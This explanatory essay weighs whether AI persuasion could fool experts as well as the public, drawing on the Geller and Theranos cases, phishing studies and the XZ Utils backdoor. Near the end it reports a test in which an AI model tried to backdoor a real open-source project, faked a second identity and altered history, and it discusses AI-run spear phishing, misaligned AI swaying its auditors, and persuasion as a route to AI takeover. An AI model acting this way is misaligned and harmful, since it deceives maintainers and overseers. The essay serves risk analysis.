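GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, sometimes gave in to specialists who were right, and about a fifth of its concessions came in its first message. GPT-5 replaced it for the fourth experiment and did not concede once in 702 conversations. Across all four experiments, the AI abandoned a false answer in 11 percent of the conversations with people who disagreed with it, so the rate for GPT-4.5 alone must have been higher. The researchers dropped some of the hardest positions to defend before the fourth experiment, but even on the questions that remained, GPT-4.5 had conceded 4.6 percent of the time when arguing for a false answer.

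## Uri Geller and Elizabeth Holmes before the public and before specialists

A persuader with something to hide can often decide what an expert gets to see, whereas the physicians who got wrong advice from AI could look at the same scan or case notes as the AI. Uri Geller, an Israeli performer who claimed psychic powers, and Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos claimed to have reinvented the blood test, both won over a large public and also faced experts in person. People remember them because they got so far, so their cases can help explain how experts are fooled, but not how often.

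### Geller and the physicists

Geller became famous in the early 1970s for bending spoons and copying hidden drawings on television. After he appeared on the BBC in 1973, British viewers phoned in to report that their own cutlery had bent.

That August, Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff, two laser physicists at the Stanford Research Institute in California, spent a week testing whether Geller could reproduce drawings he had not seen. In most trials he sat in a double-walled steel room while someone outside chose a picture. In others he sat in a copper cage that blocked radio signals. Geller could decline any trial, and he declined three of the thirteen. Two judges then matched all ten of his responses to the right pictures, which would happen by luck about once in 3.6 million attempts. In a separate test, an experimenter shook a die inside a closed steel box. Geller passed in two of ten rounds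 and named the upper face correctly in the other eight. The chance of guessing all eight correctly is about one in 1.7 million.

The physicists' paper also reports failures. Geller declined to match any of his drawings to 100 pictures in sealed envelopes, and the drawings he made corresponded to the pictures no better than chance. He also produced nothing when an outsider drew a picture, locked it in the shielded room and left. Targ and Puthoff saw metal bend in their laboratory, but wrote that they had been unable to observe it under adequate controls. So the metal bending that had made Geller famous on television did not meet even these sympathetic physicists' standard, and other feats won them over.

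TIME's *New Flap Over Uri* reported that parapsychologists were jubilant when *Nature* published the paper in October 1974. But the journal's editors called the paper "weak in design and presentation" and some of its methods "naive", and said they were publishing it partly so that other researchers could judge its quality. In the same week, *New Scientist* ran a 16-page exposé by Joseph Hanlon, a physicist. Hanlon was at first somewhat inclined to believe in Geller, but after two months of collecting reports of cheating and evasion, he concluded that Geller was a good magician.

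John Taylor, a mathematical physicist at King's College London, saw Geller's feats in the BBC studio and wrote a book about metal bending. He gave up his belief that the feats were real only after several years of stricter tests.

### Why conjuring mattered more than physics

Odds of a million to one rule out luck but not a trick. Suppose someone gives psychic powers a one in a million chance before hearing about the die. By Bayes' rule, if luck is the only alternative, a result 1.7 million times more likely with psychic powers than without them raises that chance to about 63 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance that a performer could and would get past the controls, the result is at most 20 times more likely with psychic powers, and the chance rises only to about one in 50,000.

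Everything depends on the 5 percent, and training in physics is little help in estimating it. Physicists study things that don't try to deceive them, and their precautions tend to be against physical signals, such as the radio waves that the copper cage kept out. A conjuror would worry more about who else is in the building and what happens between trials, when everyone has relaxed. Even Hanlon, according to TIME, suggested a gadget, a tiny radio receiver that Geller's sponsor, a doctor with patents in medical electronics, might have put in one of Geller's teeth. A receiver would not easily explain the drawings Geller made inside the copper cage.

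The psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann later reported that Geller could have used simpler methods, such as peeking through a hole in the wall of the shielded room or listening to the experimenters over an intercom. Targ and Puthoff had written that the audio link carried sound only from Geller to the experimenters and that they had found no leaks. Nobody can now establish how Geller did each drawing, but a test that leaves his method uncertain can't support a claim of psychic powers.

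Geller had more trouble impressing people who knew conjuring. Ray Hyman, a psychologist who had worked as a magician, visited the Stanford Research Institute in 1972 for the US Defense Department's research agency and concluded that Geller was using ordinary tricks. The magician James Randi reproduced the spoon bending by sleight of hand and wrote a book about Geller's methods. Johnny Carson, a television host who had once performed magic, asked Randi how to prevent cheating before Geller appeared on *The Tonight Show* in August 1973. Randi advised the show to supply its own props and keep Geller and his companions away from them. Geller spent about twenty minutes on the air without performing a single feat and said he didn't feel strong.

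The failure hardly hurt Geller's career. Many viewers seem to have taken it as a sign that his powers were real, reasoning that a magician's tricks would have worked.

Magicians weren't always reliable judges of Geller either. Artur Zorka, an Atlanta magician, tested him in 1975 and reported that he could find no trick. Someone who knows how tricks generally work can still miss a particular one, especially when seeing it for the first time.

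Randi later came close to running an experiment on the question. In 1979 a laboratory for psychic research opened at Washington University in St. Louis under the physicist Peter Phillips. Randi sent Phillips a list of precautions and arranged for two teenage magicians to volunteer as psychics. They fooled the staff for about two years, largely because the laboratory let them handle the objects and change the conditions. Their successes mostly stopped when the laboratory tightened its controls.

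The teenagers had none of Geller's fame and little of his experience as a performer. If they could fool researchers in a physicist's laboratory, then Geller's success with physicists is poor evidence that his skill at persuading television audiences carried over to experts. Physicists, like television audiences, lacked knowledge of conjuring. Targ and Puthoff weren't experts by the definition used here, because they needed that knowledge to judge the claim that no trick had taken place.

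Targ and Puthoff's incentives may have made matters worse over time, since their fame, according to The New York Review of Books, came to rest mainly on having validated Geller. *Psychics and Scientists*, a review of their later book *Mind-Reach*, notes that the book is full of striking episodes that they admit fell short of their own standard for "hard" evidence. Writing this way suits the public better than specialists.

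### Theranos and its doubters

Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, and promised to run hundreds of tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. She became a rising star, and people compared her to Steve Jobs (Korosec, *Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes Charged With Massive Fraud By SEC*, 2018). Private investors valued the company at $9 billion before the *Wall Street Journal* began questioning its technology in 2015 (Axios, *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"*, 2018).

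The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) that Theranos had raised more than $700 million by deceiving investors. Holmes settled that case, but in 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors and acquitted her of the charges concerning patients. In *USA v. Holmes* (2025), an appeals court upheld the convictions of Holmes and her business partner, Ramesh Balwani, and an order to repay $452 million. According to CBS News' *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*, the court called the promise of hundreds of tests from one drop of blood a "mirage".

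Much of Holmes's mass persuasion began with one-on-one persuasion. She gave long interviews to journalists, their articles made her famous, and Theranos then showed the articles to investors. The SEC's complaint covered false statements in media articles as well as in presentations and product demonstrations (Brennan, 2018, *SEC Charges Theranos With Widespread Fraud*). Such fame can help in a private meeting even if mass and one-on-one persuasion are unrelated skills, because the listener already believes that other people have checked the claims.

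Holmes's directors included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger and General James Mattis. Two others had medical backgrounds but were not specialists in laboratory testing. Bill Frist, a former senator, had been a transplant surgeon, and William Foege, an epidemiologist, had run the Centers for Disease Control. Wealthy families, including the Waltons and the DeVoses, invested large sums but had no particular reason to know how much blood a laboratory test needs.

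Specialists were often unimpressed by Holmes. Phyllis Gardner, a Stanford professor of medicine who had worked for a company that made drug patches, told the teenage Holmes that her first idea, a patch to diagnose and treat infections, could not work. Shane Weber, a diagnostics specialist at the drug company Pfizer, reviewed Theranos in 2008. Weber testified at Holmes's trial to finding the company's answers to technical questions evasive and advising Pfizer not to work with it. Theranos later sent the pharmacy chain Walgreens a favorable report that carried Pfizer's logo but that Theranos had written itself. Holmes admitted in court to adding the logo.

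Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant hired by Walgreens, was skeptical of Theranos. In the 2018 book *Bad Blood*, John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed Theranos, describes how Hunter asked to see the company's laboratory and proposed comparing its results for 50 patients with those of Stanford's hospital. Theranos refused both requests. Walgreens went ahead with the deal anyway, partly because its executives feared that a competitor would sign one first. Holmes never had to persuade Hunter, because the people with the authority to sign were not the ones who understood the technology.

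A refusal like this is some evidence of fraud, though companies with real inventions also keep secrets. If 30 percent of honest companies and 95 percent of dishonest ones would refuse such a comparison, someone who had put the chance of fraud at 10 percent should raise it to about 26 percent. That is far from proof, but it would justify insisting on the comparison before putting machines in pharmacies.

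Some experts did believe Holmes. Channing Robertson, who had taught her chemical engineering at Stanford, became an adviser and director. Partner Fund Management, a hedge fund with a specialist health care team, invested about $96 million. In 2010, at Walgreens' request, scientists at Johns Hopkins University met Holmes, including specialists in laboratory medicine. They looked through the data she brought and signed a letter describing the technology as novel and sound. According to Carreyrou, a clinical toxicologist in the group had asked for a device to try in the hospital's own laboratory, and Holmes agreed but never sent one.

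The Food and Drug Administration also cleared a Theranos test for a herpes virus in 2015, and there is no sign that this was a mistake. It was only one test among hundreds, but its clearance probably made the company's other claims easier to believe.

### What experts could check for themselves

Theranos controlled its demonstrations much as Geller controlled many of his. The regulator alleged that Theranos took finger-prick samples from prospective investors in a room containing its own analyzers, then often ran the samples on other manufacturers' machines. The results could be accurate, and a visiting pathologist who compared them with an earlier blood test would have found nothing wrong. The false claim was about which machine had produced them, and the visitor had no way to check that.

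The company lost this control when it began selling tests to the public, because outsiders could then check them without having to out-argue Holmes or even meet her. Bill Maris, who ran the investment firm Google Ventures, told *Business Insider* that a member of its life science team had gone to a Walgreens and taken the test, which was enough to raise doubts. In 2015 researchers led by a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai sent 60 healthy adults for the same common blood tests at Theranos and two established laboratories. Theranos reported abnormal results 1.6 times as often as the other two laboratories.

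The table compares some of these encounters.

| Who judged | Knew the relevant subject | Ran a test the persuader did not control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targ and Puthoff | No | Only in part | Believed Geller |
| Carson, advised by Randi | Yes | Yes | Geller did nothing |
| Theranos's best-known directors | No | No | Believed Holmes |
| Johns Hopkins scientists | Yes | No | Wrote a favorable letter |
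| Weber at Pfizer | Yes | No | Advised against Theranos |
| Google Ventures | Partly | Yes | Did not invest |

The Johns Hopkins scientists and Weber all knew the subject and had to rely on what Theranos gave them, but they reached opposite conclusions. Relevant knowledge seems to help people notice an evasive answer or a missing number. It doesn't help much when the persuader supplies convincing numbers and nobody can check where they came from. An independent test matters more then, but someone has to know what to test, and the precautions in Carson's studio came from a magician. Knowing how to check isn't always enough, since even computer security professionals fall for deception.

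We can't tell from these rows how often specialists are fooled. Suppose 1,000 founders with worthless inventions each approach ten specialists. If 1 percent of the specialists believe them, 100 will be convinced, enough to fill several books. If 20 percent do, 2,000 will be convinced, and the books might read much the same. Most founders whom every specialist turned away never became famous, so the record leaves out many cases in which specialists weren't fooled.

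Experts can also accept a surprising claim because they have checked it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, had verified the reasoning, but as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains, AI-written Lean code needs some further tests before anyone relies on it. The committee therefore spent its time checking whether the definitions matched the standard ones. Its paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish the claim, so the members wrote stronger tests, which the submission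 passed. They had not asked for the proof, and they complained that it failed to credit earlier work properly, so charm and goodwill probably don't explain their verdict. The AI succeeded because it was good at mathematics, and a much more eloquent system with a flawed proof would have failed the same tests. The committee's acceptance therefore gives no reason to expect that this AI could persuade a toxicologist to approve a drug.

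## Security professionals who were deceived

Security specialists know how to check a message, but they have to suspect it first. Attackers often rely on social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up access, money or information. The most familiar form is phishing, in which they send a message that seems to come from a trusted sender, usually to get a password or install harmful software.

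### Troy Hunt's mailing list

Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their details have appeared in a data breach. In March 2025 he was in London, tired and jet-lagged, when an email arrived that seemed to come from Mailchimp, the company that sends his newsletter. It led him to believe he could not send the newsletter unless he logged in and fixed a problem. He typed his password and a one-time security code into a fake page and realized the mistake moments later. Before he could change the password, the attacker had copied about 16,000 subscriber records.

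Hunt knew a lot about phishing. He writes in *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List* that he had spent a couple of hours the day before at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, discussing how to promote a login method that resists phishing. He had also spotted countless similar messages before. He mainly blames tiredness, but also the message itself, which was urgent enough to act on but not so alarming that it looked odd.

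Hunt's password manager, which fills in passwords on sites it recognizes, did not fill in his password this time. He ignored this warning because the same thing often happens on genuine sites when a company uses more than one web address. Mailchimp also made him log in again on every visit, so typing the password felt normal. His phone had hidden the sender's address. It looked obviously wrong when he later saw it on a computer, but he had already decided to log in by then.

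Hunt doubts that the attacker had singled him out, since someone who runs another well-known website received the same email. An attacker who sends enough messages will reach some careful people at a bad moment. If a specialist recognizes 99.9 percent of phishing messages and receives 1,000 of them, the chance of falling for at least one is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Someone who is very good at spotting phishing can therefore still fall for it once, and Hunt's case can't show how much better specialists are than other people.

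### The volunteer who helped with XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system depend on it. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009 without pay. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, harmless improvements. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed what followed in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

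In the spring of 2022, two other correspondents complained on the project's mailing list that it was moving too slowly, and they soon urged Collin to hand it over. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do, and reminded them that this was "an unpaid hobby project". One of them expressed sympathy, then asked again why he didn't pass the work on. Their email addresses don't seem to have appeared anywhere else online, so the attacker probably invented both people. By the end of the year, Tan could add code to the project directly.

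Cox thinks the pressure worked, but it may only have hastened a decision Collin was already making. Collin was overworked and Tan had been useful, and in May, before the harshest messages arrived, Collin wrote that Tan might have a bigger role in future.

In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) analyzed Tan's contributions over almost two and a half years. Most of the material was documentation and translations rather than code, and Tan also answered users' questions and reviewed other people's work competently. Only eight of the changes were malicious, all made in 2024. Przymus and Durieux conclude that it is very hard to tell an attacker like this from a keen volunteer.

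In February 2024 Tan added a backdoor, which would have let the attacker run commands on other people's computers without logging in. Debian and Fedora, two large Linux projects, included the new version in their test releases. When testing tools reported errors in it, Tan published a supposed fix that drew attention away from the real cause.

Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident in March, when he was running unrelated performance tests and noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of computing power. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), his message announcing the discovery, that a login attempt took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered an odd error from a few weeks earlier. He wrote in a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) that the discovery "really required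 a lot of coincidences".

Freund described himself as "not a security researcher". He succeeded where others had failed because he measured something Tan did not control, and the result looked wrong.

Collin was well qualified to judge Tan's code, most of which was fine. But he had little way to tell who Tan was, much as the physicists who tested Uri Geller could judge their instruments but not a conjuror. Years of good work were weak evidence of honesty, because a patient attacker would do good work too. Trusting Tan was still reasonable, because nearly all volunteers are honest and a maintainer who turned them all away would soon have no help.

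### Compliance without a change of belief

Hunt was phished while doing what he normally does when an account needs attention. He didn't have to give up a considered belief first, as a toxicologist who thinks a drug is dangerous would before approving it. He never decided that phishing was harmless or that strangers should have his password, and he would have rejected both ideas at once if someone had argued for them. Collin did come to trust Tan, but nobody had to argue him out of distrust first.

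Expertise protects people from this kind of deception only if something prompts them to use it:

P(deceived) = 1 − P(check) × P(detection, given a check)

The table uses invented figures, in which a specialist who stops to check a message detects 95 percent of deceptions and a layperson who checks detects 40 percent.

| How often something prompts a check | Specialist deceived | Layperson deceived |
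|---|---|---|
| Always | 5% | 60% |
| Half the time | 53% | 80% |
| One time in five | 81% | 92% |

The layperson is twelve times as likely as the specialist to be deceived when both always check, but they do almost equally badly when both rarely check. Specialists presumably become suspicious more often than laypeople, so the real gap should be wider than the bottom row suggests, though tiredness and habit can narrow it.

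Unlike phishing, an argument tends to invite scrutiny. A toxicologist who is told that a dangerous drug is safe notices the disagreement and looks for mistakes. Success at phishing specialists is therefore poor evidence that someone can win arguments with them.

An AI model can warn a tired person who doesn't think to question an email. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that AI models recognized phishing much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. In a larger test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 genuine ones. With so few genuine emails, the true false-alarm rate could still be 15 percent.

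Passkeys, the login method Hunt had been discussing, avoid the problem because they work only on the genuine site, whether or not the user notices a fake one.

### How often people fall for phishing

In their 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and sent them simulated phishing messages. The share of recipients who clicked a link was 12 percent for a generic message, 54 percent for a message by human experts, 54 percent for messages that AI had researched and written, and 56 percent for AI messages that a person had checked.

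Each group had only about 25 members, so the AI's true click rate could have been more than 25 percentage points above or below the experts'. That makes the result weak evidence that AI had caught up with human experts, though people took it as such. The experts also wrote one message for their whole group, whereas the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same 101 participants, so it adds no new evidence on this point.

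In a much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. Either AI models or a senior researcher wrote the personalized emails after looking up public information about each recipient.

| Message | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
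| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues give the rate for AI personalization as 10.0 percent because they divide by emails sent instead of emails delivered. They conclude that personalization nearly tripled the click rate. This probably overstates its effect, since everyone who got a personalized message had public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. Among people with public information, about 6 percent clicked on generic messages, so personalization came closer to doubling the rate.

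The AI did worst with the people who had the most public information, only 6.3 percent of whom clicked. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles into vaguer messages, though people with a large public presence may also be more cautious.

The researcher did more than twice as well as the AI after spending only seven minutes on each target. But Czybik and colleagues used small models that an attacker could run privately, and they had warned all the staff that a phishing exercise was coming. Neither they nor Heiding and colleagues tested anything close to the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether human experts still do better than AI.

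Personalization clearly helped here, though it made little difference in the political experiments. A false request can look routine when the sender knows where the target works, whereas knowing someone's age and party does little to improve an argument about pensions.

Clicking a link is less serious than what Hunt did, since a person can click out of curiosity and then refuse to enter a password. These experiments also don't show how much security knowledge protects people, because Heiding and colleagues did not compare participants from different fields, and Czybik and colleagues had no information about their participants' backgrounds.

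### What training achieved at a large health system

If lack of knowledge were the main problem, training should help a great deal. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) tested whether training helps at UC San Diego Health, where 19,789 employees received simulated phishing emails over eight months. Employees in the four training groups saw training material when they clicked, while those in the control group saw an error page.

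Training lowered the average click rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Click rates did not detectably depend on how recently employees had completed their compulsory annual course. More than half of the training sessions that followed a click ended within ten seconds, so the training failed partly because people did not read the material.

The email's content mattered far more. Click rates for the ten messages ranged from 1.8 to 30.8 percent. The two least successful messages were about passwords and accounts, which training usually warns about. The most successful looked like a routine notice about workplace policy. This fits the idea that people resist deception mainly when something reminds them to be suspicious.

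Over the whole study, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once. If every employee had been equally likely to fall for any given message, about two thirds would have clicked at least once. The actual figure isn't far below that, so a small group of unusually careless people can't have been responsible for most of the clicks. An employee who falls for one message may be alert when the next one arrives.

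### Bulk and targeted deception

An attacker who wants access to an organization through any account needs only one person to make a mistake. If each of n recipients independently has a chance p of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The next table applies this formula to the click rates from the German university.

| Message | One particular target | Any of 20 people | Any of 100 people |
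|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, 4.1% | 4% | 57% | 98% |
| Personalized by AI, 10.4% | 10% | 89% | More than 99.9% |
| Personalized by a researcher, 24.2% | 24% | 99.6% | More than 99.9% |

Even a mediocre message sent to 100 people is almost certain to work on someone, so better writing barely improves the attacker's odds, and training that cut the click rate by a point or two would barely reduce them. But even the best of these messages fails three times in four against a particular target. The attacker can try again, but repeated attempts may make the target suspicious.

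Besides writing a good email, a targeted attacker therefore has to find out what the target would consider normal, present a believable identity and sometimes wait years. Barracuda Networks, which sells email security, estimates that personalized phishing makes up 0.1 percent of phishing emails but is involved in 66 percent of breaches, according to Czybik and colleagues. A click rate two to six times higher can't account for a difference that large. Attackers presumably save personal approaches for valuable targets and put more work into what happens after the click.

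AI has made it cheaper to research targets and write emails to them. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to do both by hand for one target, while their AI system did it for about four cents. At the German university, the AI emails cost about three cents each, or 29 cents per click. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, which would cost about $4 at an average American wage, or $17 per click.

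That saving matters most to attackers with many targets, who can now send thousands of personalized emails for little more than the price of generic ones. In Heiding and colleagues' economic model, an attacker in a low-wage country would have to target at least 2,859 people to recover the cost of developing such a system, and over 54,000 if few clicks led to any money. An attacker who needs one particular engineer has little reason to care about saving four dollars, and would pay it to raise the chance of success from 10 to 24 percent.

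### Approaches to individual specialists in 2026

Attackers still went after specialists one at a time in 2026. In September they used fake video calls to target people who maintain software for the Rust programming language, according to *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls* (Kovacs, 2026). *North Korea's job interview scam runs both ways* (Zorz, 2026) describes fake job interviews that North Korean hackers set up with software developers. Chinese hackers posed as a former White House official and an economist to get into the accounts of American AI policy experts, according to *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026).

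Calls, interviews and emails from colleagues are normal in these people's work, so none of the targets had to accept an unusual claim. The campaigns suggest that attackers consider individual specialists worth the effort, but they aren't evidence that AI made the approaches more convincing. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that, according to Amazon, generative AI helps the hackers disguise harmful software, but that is a different task from winning someone's trust.

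The closest AI parallel to the XZ affair came from a test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model spent 34 hours trying to get a backdoor into a real software project. When challenged, it used a false second identity to vouch for itself and altered the project's history. So a model can attempt the kind of deception Tan used, including fake supporters. But Tan's campaign lasted about 600 times as long, and Tan spent most of it giving Collin no reason to challenge anything.

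AI can't do much to shorten the time a maintainer takes to trust a stranger, but it could reduce the work an attacker has to do during that time. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could produce believable contributions to build false credibility. One attacker might then run a hundred fake volunteers, each doing helpful work on a different project. If each had a 3 percent chance of becoming a trusted maintainer, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 95 percent. Maintainers would probably respond by giving less weight to useful work from strangers, which would also make it harder for honest newcomers to earn their trust.

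## Which kind of persuasion each AI threat model needs

A threat model is an account of how a particular harm would come about, including whom someone would have to influence. An intruder who can use any employee's password needs only one of hundreds of people to make a mistake, but one who wants control of a particular piece of software has to win over its maintainer. The larger harms that people fear from AI persuasion differ in the same way, so evidence that AI can sway the public matters a great deal for some of them and hardly at all for others.

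### Six threat models

The table compares six threat models in their typical forms. The entries are rough judgments, since nobody has measured most of these things.

| Threat model | Whom the persuader needs | How many | For how long | Can they check the claims? | If one of them reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaying an election | Voters, especially undecided ones | Thousands to millions | Until they vote | Often, but few bother | Little changes |
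| Building a mass following for an AI or its owner | Ordinary users | Thousands of devoted followers or millions of casual ones | Years | Rarely, since much of the appeal is emotional | Critics gain a story, but most followers stay |
| Seizure of power by a small group with AI's help | Military officers and security officials | A few to several hundred | Until the group is in control | Hardly, since the claims are about other people's intentions | The plot may collapse |
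| Winning over senior officials or company leaders | The leaders and often their advisers | One to a few dozen | Until the decision is final | Yes, through their staff | The persuader may lose access |
| Recruiting specialists for weapons work | Scientists and engineers | A handful | Months or years | Technical claims yes, the employer's real purpose much less | The police may investigate |
| Fraud or intrusion | Anyone with money or access | Often one | Minutes to days, occasionally years | Usually, if they think of it | The attacker loses one victim, or sometimes the whole operation |

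An election suits a mass persuader best because changing a small fraction of votes can be enough to win. If a million people vote and the margin is 1 percentage point, about 5,000 voters changing sides would reverse the result, and it doesn't matter which 5,000. A campaign can therefore ignore every economist who rejects its tax plan. The hard part is getting voters to listen at all, as the reply rates for campaign texts showed.

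A campaign needs a voter's support on one day, while a movement has to keep its followers for years. People's use of AI companions, chatbots they treat as friends or partners, suggests that some users would stay. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, says that companion apps have attracted tens of millions of users, some of whom have become strongly dependent on them. It also cites recent research suggesting that people find AI content more persuasive when they interact with the system for longer and in more personal ways.

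But people who are attached to a chatbot don't necessarily obey its owner. In eight weeks, Kalla's covert chatbot barely changed its users' views on an economic policy. A companion that openly asked for political support might do better with people who love it, or it might put them off.

A large following could also help with small audiences. An official who would never take advice from a chatbot may still listen to 50,000 constituents who do, so the chatbot could influence the official without being good at convincing officials. Press coverage of Elizabeth Holmes helped Theranos with investors in a similar way.

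People planning to seize power need to persuade a much smaller group, mainly those who command troops or control communications. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) gives the example of generals who come to believe that all the other generals support a coup. This belief can be self-fulfilling. Suppose each of ten generals would join only if at least six others were joining. If each becomes convinced that the rest have agreed, all ten may join, even though none of them supported the coup beforehand.

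Military expertise doesn't help a general much in judging the claim, which is about what colleagues privately intend, just as expertise in physics didn't much help the physicists who tested Uri Geller. But generals can talk to each other, and one loyal general who reports the approach may end the plot. AI could also do work that used to need willing human staff, so plotters would have fewer people to win over.

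Senior officials and company leaders can't be experts on every subject they decide on, but they employ specialists. An outsider who wants a minister's approval therefore has to convince the minister's specialists too, or find a minister who will go ahead without their support. Walgreens' executives, for example, went ahead despite their own consultant's doubts.

An AI system that already works as an adviser has an easier task, since its users come to it for help and may not check everything it says. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an experiment in which AI raised the error rate of 108 people by 40 percentage points in half an hour. The participants had money at stake and worked on realistic scenarios with 40,000 words of documents. The result is more like physicians deferring to wrong advice than like people losing an argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*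 also raises the concern that misaligned AI systems could influence the judgment of the people who audit them.

Recruiting specialists for weapons work most resembles the problem of the skeptical toxicologist. A biologist knows the subject well enough to check technical claims and probably objects to the project. The objection is largely moral, so a long list of facts about biology would not answer it. A recruiter who hides the purpose of the work avoids the argument, and the biologist complies without changing their beliefs, as phishing victims do.

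AI might also make expert recruits less necessary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Some experts reply that novices still face serious obstacles in obtaining equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. Researchers disagree about whether AI mainly helps malicious people who already have expertise or those who have little. If it mainly helps experts, a group without one would still have to persuade an expert to help.

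Fraud and intrusion can rely on either mass persuasion or one-on-one persuasion. A fraudster can try thousands of strangers and lose little when one of them complains. But when an intruder has spent two years earning a maintainer's trust, the whole effort can fail if one person notices something odd.

### Repeated approaches and the risk of a report

A simple model shows how much depends on whether people report an approach. Suppose a persuader needs one person's help and asks people one at a time. Each approach succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person raises an alarm with probability d, and the attempt is over. If the person refuses but tells nobody, the persuader moves on to the next person and is no worse off than before. So the overall chance of success, S, satisfies

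S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If a persuader succeeds in only 5 percent of attempts and 30 percent of failures raise an alarm, the chance of success before any alarm is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 0.15. If only 5 percent of failures raise an alarm, the chance is about 0.51. The persuader is no more convincing in the second case, but makes about ten attempts on average before succeeding or raising an alarm, instead of three.

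The formula is simpler when written in odds:

S / (1 − S) = [p / (1 − p)] / d

A persuader gains as much from halving the share of failed attempts that people report as from doubling the odds that each attempt works. Either change doubles the persuader's overall odds of success. An organization can halve those odds by getting twice as many people to report failed attempts, which may be easier than teaching everyone to resist.

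Some threat models require several recruits. If the persuader has to win them over one at a time before the first alarm, the chance of recruiting each additional person is again S, so the chance of recruiting k people is S^k.

| Approaches that succeed (p) | Failures that raise an alarm (d) | Chance of getting one recruit | Three recruits | Ten recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 15% | 0.3% | Almost zero |
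| 5% | 5% | 51% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 30% | 77% | 46% | 7% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% | 86% | 61% |

A plot that needs ten people will usually fail even if half of those asked agree, provided that 30 percent of the rest report it. Both percentages are invented, and the true ones surely vary. For example, more people would presumably report an invitation to a coup than an odd request from a supplier.

The model assumes that p and d are the same for everyone, that one person's response doesn't affect another's, and that a single alarm stops everything. It also assumes that nobody who agrees confesses later and that the persuader never runs out of people to ask. The last assumption is often wrong, because only a few people may be able to grant what the persuader wants. If the persuader needs one recruit and has five candidates rather than an unlimited number, the chance of success falls from 51 to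 21 percent when 5 percent of failures raise an alarm, and from 15 to 13 percent when 30 percent do.

Changing other assumptions can help the persuader. Someone who starts with the most sympathetic people has a higher p at first, and the authorities may ignore a warning. AI could also hold many conversations at once, so several people could agree before an alarm spreads. But recruits can have second thoughts, especially if the plot takes years.

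Theranos benefited from silence, since Pfizer's doubts apparently never reached Walgreens, whereas one public message from Andres Freund ended the XZ deception.

Complaints do less damage to mass persuasion than to an attempt to recruit a few powerful people. If a campaign plans to show a misleading message to a million people over ten days and a complaint stops it after five, half a million people have still seen it. If a plan to recruit ten generals is stopped halfway, it may achieve nothing, and the authorities will know whom to watch. A mass campaign is also visible from the start, so a complaint reveals little new to its opponents. Complaints can still get accounts removed or turn voters against a candidate, but a mass campaign can survive many of them.

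Covert persuasion through a popular chatbot is an exception. It reaches an enormous audience, but it depends on the people who built it staying silent, and any one of them could reveal it to all the users at once.

### Persuasion early in a takeover

Linch considers superhuman persuasion central to many of the most likely ways AI could take over, including many of the earliest. This could be true partly because an AI without its own factories, weapons or secure computers depends on people to act for it. Influence over people would then be most useful to the AI at the start, before it had other kinds of power.

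To count as "superhuman" in Linch's sense, an AI would have to be meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects, for example better than Bill Clinton at politics and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. It would not have to hypnotize anyone or discover words that hijack the brain.

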